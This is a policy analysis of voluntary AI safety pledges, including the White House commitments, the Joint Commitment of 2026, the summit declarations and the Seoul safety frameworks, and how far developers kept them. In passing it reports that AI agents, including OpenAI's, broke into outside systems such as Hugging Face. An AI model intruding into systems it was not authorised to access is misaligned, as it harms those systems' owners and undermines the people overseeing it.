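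The choice of models also matters. The researchers judged Google on Gemini 1.0, although newer versions were available by the end of 2024. They judged Salesforce on XGen-7B, a small model that its commitments did not cover because the company had released it before signing.

Security is the area where companies are most likely to have complied without publishing evidence. A company has good reason not to publish details of how it guards its most valuable files, and some information may belong to a government or another company. But at least one company passed each security question on published evidence, so some disclosure is possible. The researchers reasonably gave Meta no credit for publishing a statement that it intended to introduce insider-threat detection, since this only repeated the promise.

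The 53% is best read as the share of the promises, as one group of researchers interpreted them, for which companies had published convincing evidence. True compliance could be higher, because some companies may have done more than they published, or lower, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, they gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

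### Did signing change what companies did?

The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. The July group had spent two more months under the commitments, but the groups also differed in other ways, so the gap is not clear evidence that the extra time helped.

Six of the July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Its members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is too few to tell whether early signing or Forum membership explains the higher scores, but Inflection's score offers no evidence that signing early helped.

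Membership earned companies some points, because the researchers treated the Forum as evidence that companies shared information about risks with one another. Leaving out the two questions this affected narrows the gap only slightly, from 33.8 percentage points to 30.5. The default passes helped the September group more, because it included more companies with no image or sound models, so they don't explain why the July group did better. Without the default passes, the July group passed 67.7% of the questions that applied to it, and the September group passed 37.6%.

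A more likely explanation is that the Forum's members were the largest or most safety-minded frontier developers, and had more staff to test models and write reports. Some were probably already more careful before they signed. The White House had also drafted the commitments with frontier developers in mind, so fewer of them applied to the work of a company like Adobe or Palantir.

Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so they had no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. They also did not score any companies that had not signed. The dates in their evidence show that some of the conduct that earned points came before the promise. The automated search looked for actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. Salesforce received credit for protecting children based on evidence from 2019, and Meta passed two questions, on climate research and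 education, with material it had published in 2022.

The clearest example is external red-teaming. Eight companies passed that question, but for four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) the only evidence was their part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The challenge was held at a hackers' conference in August 2023, and those four companies did not sign until September. They were therefore not keeping a promise when they took part, though they may have joined because they expected to sign.

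There is also some evidence that the commitments changed practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month they promised to set up or join such a body. Google extended its reward scheme to generative AI later that year and titled the announcement "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". Both steps came soon after the promises and matched them closely, so the commitments probably affected at least their timing. OpenAI, however, had opened its own reward scheme three months before it signed.

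All 16 companies got credit for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group. Many organisations that had made no pledge also joined, so membership is weak evidence that the pledge had any effect.

### What the companies said for themselves

A year after the first signing, Heikkilä (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and reported the answers in the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the answers, the companies could point to progress on red-teaming and watermarking and to spending on safety research, but had less to show for information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report problems, and public reporting.

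The companies were describing their own work and would be expected to flatter themselves, so their weak results on some commitments are more telling. The pattern broadly agrees with the scores Wang and colleagues later gave. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, told Heikkilä that the administration was grateful for the companies' progress. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at Berkeley, said that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies follow through.

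Half of the signatories had published something about how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of these accounts. For example, Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, although that commitment was meant to cover information a company would not make public. Salesforce cited a reward scheme for reporting security flaws without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic published the most useful account, a page that lists each commitment and the actions it took to meet it, so readers can find the evidence even if they disagree with Anthropic's judgement of its own work.

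### The Joint Commitment of 2026

The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the 2023 commitments. It later began seeking its own, and in August 2026 officials met several developers to discuss a voluntary scheme for the government to review frontier models before release, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House planned to show the details only to selected companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders would be unable to check whether companies kept their promises.

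The next agreement was public. On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All except xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign the new agreement.

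The commitment has four points, which Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described and partly quoted:

1. The company adopts technical controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends.
2. It gives its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not enter.
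3. It brings in independent outsiders to assess its work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews progress reports on the controls.

These points form a chain of checks, each of which depends on honest reporting from the one before. The controls should catch a misbehaving model, and the staff should act when that happens. The auditors should notice if the staff fail to act, and the board committee should have the power to demand changes from management. The committee will learn little if managers send it only reassuring reports.

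The agreement carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the agreement depends on outside auditors. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball noted, he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which is the agency most likely to take an interest in a broken promise because it can act against companies that deceive the public.

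Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that it left room for federal legislation, which has stalled in Congress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would be expected to prefer self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs a centre for internet research at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

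### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out what each company must now do:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
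| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

The companies gave themselves four weeks for the first three steps. That is little time to choose an auditor for work with few established methods, unless a company already has one in mind. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for EY, advises directors on more active oversight of AI. EY is one of the world's largest auditing firms and could gain business if other companies copied the agreement.

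The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when a company could say indefinitely that it was working on a commitment. On 1 January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. The new promises also specify who is responsible for keeping them. The 2023 commitments included red-teaming by independent experts, but no auditor to check the company's conduct as a whole and no role for the board. The task force has already followed up once, about nine weeks after the signing.

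But four of the five steps are formal acts, and each company will define the fifth, the standards, for itself. A company could write undemanding standards, meet them, and receive a favourable report from its auditor. As Stan pointed out, the auditors don't have to finish by any particular date. Tarn, the hypothetical company from earlier, could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, then release two more models before the auditor reported anything.

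The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because the companies agreed only to "aim" to hold the meeting by the end of January. A company whose committee first meets in March can say it tried to meet the deadline.

None of the five steps requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. In this respect the new agreement is weaker than the 2023 one, which included a separate commitment to public reporting. That reporting gave researchers most of their evidence. The auditors will presumably see far more than Wang and colleagues could, including security measures that companies keep private. But if the auditors' reports also stay private, the public will learn little beyond the fact that an audit took place.

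The agreement is also narrower than the 2023 commitments, as its four points leave out labelling, bias, rewards for outside reports and research on society's problems. That may make it easier to keep and to check, since the 2023 commitments mixed precise promises with ones that were hard to define. The five companies that signed both agreements remain publicly committed to the 2023 one, which xAI never signed.

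It will be hard to tell whether the new steps change anything, even if every company takes them on time. OpenAI, for example, set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and may need to do little more than add a review to that committee's agenda. Outsiders will not be able to tell such arrangements from new ones unless the companies disclose which teams, auditors and committees they already had in September 2026.

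## What did developers promise at the international summits?

At most international summits, developers have promised little that an outsider could check by a given date. The main exception is Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The other pledges, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to Buckingham Palace in December 2026, have gradually expanded to new subjects, but their wording on outside tests has become more cautious. The only remaining deadline is for statistics on how people use AI.

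### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the summit's best-known product, the Bletchley Declaration. No company signed, so developers promised nothing in it. The governments declared that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

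Before the summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had done so by the end of October. Her department also published a guide to nine practices it hoped to see, including "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable and what to do when a model reaches it. The companies had to describe their approach to these practices but didn't have to adopt any of them.

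Donelan asked the six companies to publish documents by a set date, and they did. This is decent evidence that a government can get companies to publish documents. It is much weaker evidence that the companies changed their practice, because all six had made the White House commitments that July and were probably describing work already under way.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI agreed with ten governments and the EU that states should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, did not join this agreement, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent, which both attended the summit.

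The agreement on testing models before release was the most important one companies made at Bletchley, but its terms were loose. The British chair's statement of the outcome, about a page long, did not specify how long before release testers would receive a model, what access they would have, or what a company would do if they found something dangerous. A company could claim to have kept the agreement whether it gave a government institute two days with a finished model or two months.

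### The Hiroshima code

Two days before the summit, the G7 governments issued an International Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. People call it the Hiroshima code because the governments began work on it under Japan's presidency. Its 11 actions cover all eight subjects of the White House commitments, from red-teaming to work on problems such as climate change.

The G7's code added that developers should publish their policies for managing risk, help write international technical standards, protect personal data and intellectual property, and keep looking for weaknesses and misuse after release. Developers should also combine internal testing with independent external testing, which is roughly what companies had already promised the White House.

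The G7 text says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. Taken literally, this would require a company to halt work on a dangerous model. But the G7 did not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to decide which risks qualify, so a developer can nearly always argue that its model's risks do not.

The code was a request from seven governments and the EU. Companies did not sign it when it came out, and it became a voluntary commitment only for those that later said they would follow it. It had no deadline and, at first, no way to check whether companies were following it. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary scheme for companies to report how they apply the code.

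### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, made safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry, so the companies knew their government was watching, as did those that made commitments in Washington.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, test and red-team their models before release, protect data and computing infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and support research on the risks of frontier systems. Most of these promises resemble those in the White House list and the Hiroshima code, though there is more on data and infrastructure and less on independent outside experts. In 2025, the alliance added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the text.

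The commitments had no deadline and no outside auditor. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of Chinese law. Since August 2023, developers of generative AI services for the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register with the internet regulator. These rules deal mostly with the content a service produces, so red-teaming for risks such as help with biological weapons might go beyond them. But a signatory may have hired a large testing team to satisfy the regulator.

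Chinese and American companies have therefore promised similar things, mostly in separate documents. No foreign developer joined the Chinese pledge, and no Chinese company took part in the Bletchley testing agreement or signed the later company pledges in New Delhi and Paris. The similar wording suggests that developers in both countries agree on what a responsible company should claim to do, but it does not show that they test to the same standard.

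### Paris and New Delhi: a change of subject

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025, and much of the programme concerned investment, jobs, energy and public access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

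The statement's signatories only noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, and developers made no new joint promise about severe risks. Some companies joined other projects. Google and OpenAI, for instance, backed an organisation that gives away software for keeping children safe online. The summit mattered to frontier safety mainly as the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

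The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction a year later. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays for Carnegie India by Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, traces how the conversation moved from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact at New Delhi. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration there, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. MeriTalk reported that the United States signed alongside China, the EU, Iran and Russia. Yet Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", Time reported. The declaration required nothing of the United States, so it could evidently sign while holding that view.

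Developers signed a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. They made two promises:

- They would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems. The Indian government wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains.
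- They would improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultures.

According to *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, the usage findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The companies should report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima scheme. The first New Delhi promise therefore has a defined product, a deadline and a place to check for it, which is rare among international pledges.

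The promise is also easy to keep. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. Both could comply by continuing this work, so the promise may have almost no effect on them. It could have more effect on companies that had published nothing, but a company could also comply by releasing a few flattering charts, because the signatories did not agree which figures to release.

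Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their connection to safety. Measuring how many people in a profession use a chatbot does little to prevent a catastrophe. Tests in more languages are more relevant, because safeguards that a company trains mainly in English can be weaker in Hindi or Zulu. But the promise concerns how well systems work in general, so a company could keep it without testing any safeguards.

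Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 research agenda, viewed the governments' declaration more favorably. He told the news agency AFP that it was "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). He wanted countries to turn such agreements into binding law. That is a reason to value a weak promise as a first step, but it would no longer hold if the next steps were equally weak.

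### The Paris Call

Severe risk returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four research and campaign groups, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

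The declaration remained open to new endorsements, so the list soon changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits Sakana AI without explanation. The company may have withdrawn, or the omission may be a clerical error.

Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris Call. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include two of the leading frontier developers and several companies with much narrower products, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters.

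Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This promise has four qualifications, and the last, consistency with existing practices and arrangements, nearly removes its effect.

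Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical company from earlier, already gives outside testers two days with each new model. It signs the Paris Call, which is consistent with its existing arrangements, and changes nothing. Later it decides that its next model is not very risky and skips the outside tests, arguing that they would have been disproportionate. In either case, an outsider would struggle to show that Tarn had broken its commitment.

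Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories, including companies, make a firmer commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This is a real obligation only in countries that have such standards, and where the standards are law, companies had to comply anyway.

The most original promise is that developers will have a way to halt the models they control, including models still in training or used only in-house. Earlier pledges dealt mainly with models intended for public release. But a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call.

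Outsiders will find this promise hard to check. Every signatory already complied in a weak sense on the first day, because any company can stop a training run by cutting the power to its computers. It matters more whether staff would notice a problem in time and could stop every copy of a misbehaving agent within minutes, but the signatories did not agree to hold drills or publish response times. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which users run on their own machines. Several of the signatories release such models. The signatories acknowledge in the declaration that users can strip out a model's safeguards, but they don't promise any specific response.

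The Paris Call often uses verbs like "acknowledge", which don't commit its signatories to action. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they don't agree to create one. They go further on test results, agreeing to publish them in a standard format, with a shared public repository. If the repository is built, outsiders could compare companies far more easily. The signatories set no date for it, and each can withhold findings that it considers sensitive.

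In the Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the official Canadian copy omits "verification". The difference matters little in practice, because neither version appoints anyone to verify anything, but it suggests that the signatories finished the text in a hurry.

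CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc noted that it also sets no shared limits on risk. Macron was more favourable, announcing that everyone had made commitments on more independent and public evaluation, on sharing alerts, and on making developers take responsibility. His summary lists the subjects fairly but leaves out the qualifications.

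### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text, a set of ten principles, came out on 4 December 2026 at a reception in Buckingham Palace. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the main headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Others concern fair shares of AI's benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education for disadvantaged people.

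None of the ten headings has a developer as its subject. Readers have to work out who must do what from statements that AI must serve people, prudence is common sense, and accountability must hold. The guidance under each heading is more specific. For instance, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A journalist could check this at a hospital or a court, though the duty falls more on the organisations that use AI than on the companies that build it.

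It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported only that the guidelines were "developed with" companies. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions contributors from those five companies and Amazon but does not list signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than agreeing to follow them.

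Ditchley ran the talks, so its description is probably the most reliable. By that description, the principles resemble the 2017 Asilomar principles, though the guests were more senior. Ditchley offers them as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, takes this to include the choices of companies and governments.

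Reports of the principles have also made them sound stronger than they are. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said that humans must always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate". The principle's heading is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". It applies only to the gravest cases, and it calls for accountability rather than control, meaning that somebody must answer for what happened even if nobody could have stopped it.

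The speakers at the launch went further than the headings. Osborne said developers must make sure "safety sets the pace of progress". If OpenAI adopted that as a rule, it would amount to a commitment to pause, but he gave no threshold at which the company would slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted ten times more resources and talent for safety and security research, but didn't say how much his own company would provide.

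### Have the promises become more exact?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see each one as a step towards something firmer, while critics say companies repeat the same promises at each summit. The table compares each text's most precise promise, its deadline and the means of checking compliance.

| Text | Most precise promise | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley safety policies (October 2023) | Publish a safety policy | Before the summit | Anyone could read the policies |
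| Bletchley testing agreement (November 2023) | Work with governments on tests before and after release | None | Government testers, with no agreed terms of access |
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Report what systems can and cannot do | None | None at first; voluntary company reports from 2025 |
| Chinese commitments (December 2024) | Red-team models before release | None | Companies' own disclosures |
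| Paris summit (February 2025) | No joint promise on severe risks | None | None |
| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | Publish anonymised findings on AI use | Next summit, in 2027 | Company reports, expected through the Hiroshima scheme |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Be able to shut down models, even in training | None | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Allow appeals to a human in the gravest decisions | None | None |

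The pledges have not become steadily more exact, since neither of the last two in the table has a deadline. Only two of the eight texts set one, and in both cases it is for a formal act, publishing something. None sets a deadline for changing daily practice, such as how long testers get with a model.

Comparing a single promise across texts is fairer than comparing whole documents, because a long document can be vague in one place and exact in another. The promise of outside testing has become weaker in one respect. In July 2023, companies promised the White House that independent experts would help to red-team their most powerful new models. The Hiroshima code also asks for external testing. By November 2026, the developers who signed the Paris Call were promising to support it only where appropriate. But the Paris promise is not limited to models beyond the current frontier, so it could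 in principle cover more models.

Critics are right that the promise to disclose what models can do has hardly changed. It appears in much the same words in the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Paris Call. Repeating a promise can still have some value if it brings in new signatories, as the Paris Call did with Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, which had not made the promise to the White House in 2023. The Paris version added little for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had.

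Supporters have a better case on the range of subjects. Nobody at Bletchley asked companies to be able to shut down a model during training, and the public repository of test results would also be new. These additions respond to actual failures or to gaps that outsiders have complained about, but both remain vaguer than the 2023 request to publish a policy before a summit.

Companies' reluctance to accept firmer terms doesn't fully explain the vagueness. Six weeks before the Paris Call, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment in Washington, which includes outside assessment without the words "where appropriate" and has since gained deadlines. One likely reason for the difference is the number of parties. Six companies negotiated with one government in Washington, while the Paris text used words such as "proportionate" that at least six governments and ten companies, from frontier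 laboratories to a maker of video presenters, could all accept.

Google and Meta signed in Washington and in New Delhi but did not sign the Paris Call, although its loose wording would have required very little of them. They may have objected to particular clauses, or preferred to follow the American government, which did not sign either. Several of the companies that did sign were already working with outside testers, so comparing signers with non-signers next year would overstate what the Paris Call achieved.

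How exact a promise is seems to depend more on how easy it is to keep than on when it was made. The exact promises, to publish a policy or some usage statistics, are easy to keep. Promises that could delay a launch, such as independent tests or a halt to training, have no date and leave plenty of room for judgement. Eight texts are too few to establish a rule, but competition between developers would produce this pattern.

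## What did the Seoul commitments require, and did the signatories deliver?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework, seven of them within a week of the deadline, which is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. But only six of the 20 have published a framework that sets thresholds and describes when the company would stop both developing and releasing a model.

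### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain eight numbered promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, gives the full text. Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of foreseeable misuse and of how well its safeguards work;
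2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without further safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
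5. keep investing in its ability to do these things, and take account of new standards and research;
6. assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the first five promises;
7. tell the public how it is carrying them out, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
8. explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

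The companies also agreed to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025. They affirmed short versions of the eight White House commitments as well. Seven of the 16 companies, including xAI and Mistral, had not made the original commitments.

The fourth promise is a pause commitment, the first in a joint pledge by companies. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below it. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, particularly welcomed this promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

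However, each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical company from earlier, decides that the intolerable level is a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. Tarn could then release a model that helps with nine steps out of ten. Tarn also runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards work. It can change an inconvenient threshold as long as it tells the public and gives its reasons. Tarn and a company with a far lower threshold could both be keeping the same pledge.

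The signatories accepted some limits on this freedom. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", should have a say in setting thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight promises. A company could keep the eighth promise by stating that it involves no outsiders.

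The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Some signatories were well behind the leaders and may have had no such model, but they had still promised to publish a framework.

### Who signed

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Zhipu in China, and the rest in the United States.

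On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, officials added more signatories to the UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that day that the new signatories were Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The rush to publish

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the companies' safety frameworks. The dates of the first versions are:

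| First published | Company | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 8 months before Seoul |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | 5 months before Seoul |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 4 days before Seoul |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | 27 days after Seoul |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | 6 weeks after Seoul, 7 months before it signed |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | 7 days before Paris |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | 4 days before Paris |
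| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | 2 days before Paris |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | 1 day before Paris |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI (draft) | Opening day |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | Second day |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | 7 days after the opening |

Nine companies published a first framework between the Seoul summit and 17 February 2025, seven of them in the last 15 days. If the publication dates had been spread at random over those nine months, the expected number in the last 15 days would have been about half a framework. No company had published a first framework in the seven months before those 15 days, and Zhu found no new ones by September 2026. A general trend toward openness about safety would not explain why first frameworks stopped appearing a week after the Paris summit.

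Other explanations for the timing are weak. No law required a framework in February 2025, since the EU's Code of Practice came out that July and California's law took effect the following January. Even without a pledge, companies might have wanted something to show at a summit full of ministers and journalists. Google DeepMind had already met the requirement but still released a new version of its framework on 4 February, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The pledge and the summit probably both influenced the timing, because companies had promised to publish frameworks and the summit set the date.

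The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called the framework a "refreshing concession" that some models may be too dangerous to release, given how hard Meta had campaigned for open-source AI. But the advocacy group pointed out that Meta had not acted entirely by choice, because it had promised at Seoul to identify intolerable risks.

The pledge very likely prompted seven of the twelve frameworks. Among the other five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, and the pledge drew on their work, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Magic published before it signed. Naver took less than four weeks, so it had probably started already. Laws in the EU and California would later have required something similar from the larger of the seven companies, so for them the pledge may have brought publication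 forward by less than a year.

### Why the counts differ

The most widely used count comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the idea of a safety framework. The December 2025 edition of its regular review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve published frameworks among the 20 signatories. METR had counted the same twelve in March 2025. Its first review, in August 2024, covered only three.

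The rise from three to twelve slightly overstates the pledge's effect, because Naver and Magic had also published frameworks by August 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted four frameworks, including Magic's but not Naver's.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to count IBM and Samsung. IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts neither document as a framework for severe risks, but it does not list the two companies among those that have published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise, and those eight must include IBM and Samsung. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, counts "more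 than a dozen" companies that published after signing, although three of its own members had published before they signed.

METR's decision to exclude IBM and Samsung fits the pledge, which called for a framework on severe risks. By the same standard, Cohere's framework is doubtful. It concentrates on harms to business customers, such as malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research on them too immature. Excluding Cohere would reduce the count from 12 of 20 to 11, while keeping Cohere and adding IBM and Samsung would raise it to 14.

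The number of frameworks counted also depends on the deadline and on whether drafts qualify. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and released the final version on 20 August, six months late. Counting only final frameworks published by the opening of the Paris summit gives nine.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, assessed both whether the first 16 signatories had published documents and what those documents said. It reported in a press release (2025) that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

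The number of developers with a published framework has not changed since February 2025, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Companies that already had a framework have done most of the recent work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller versions from five of them to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each published only one version.

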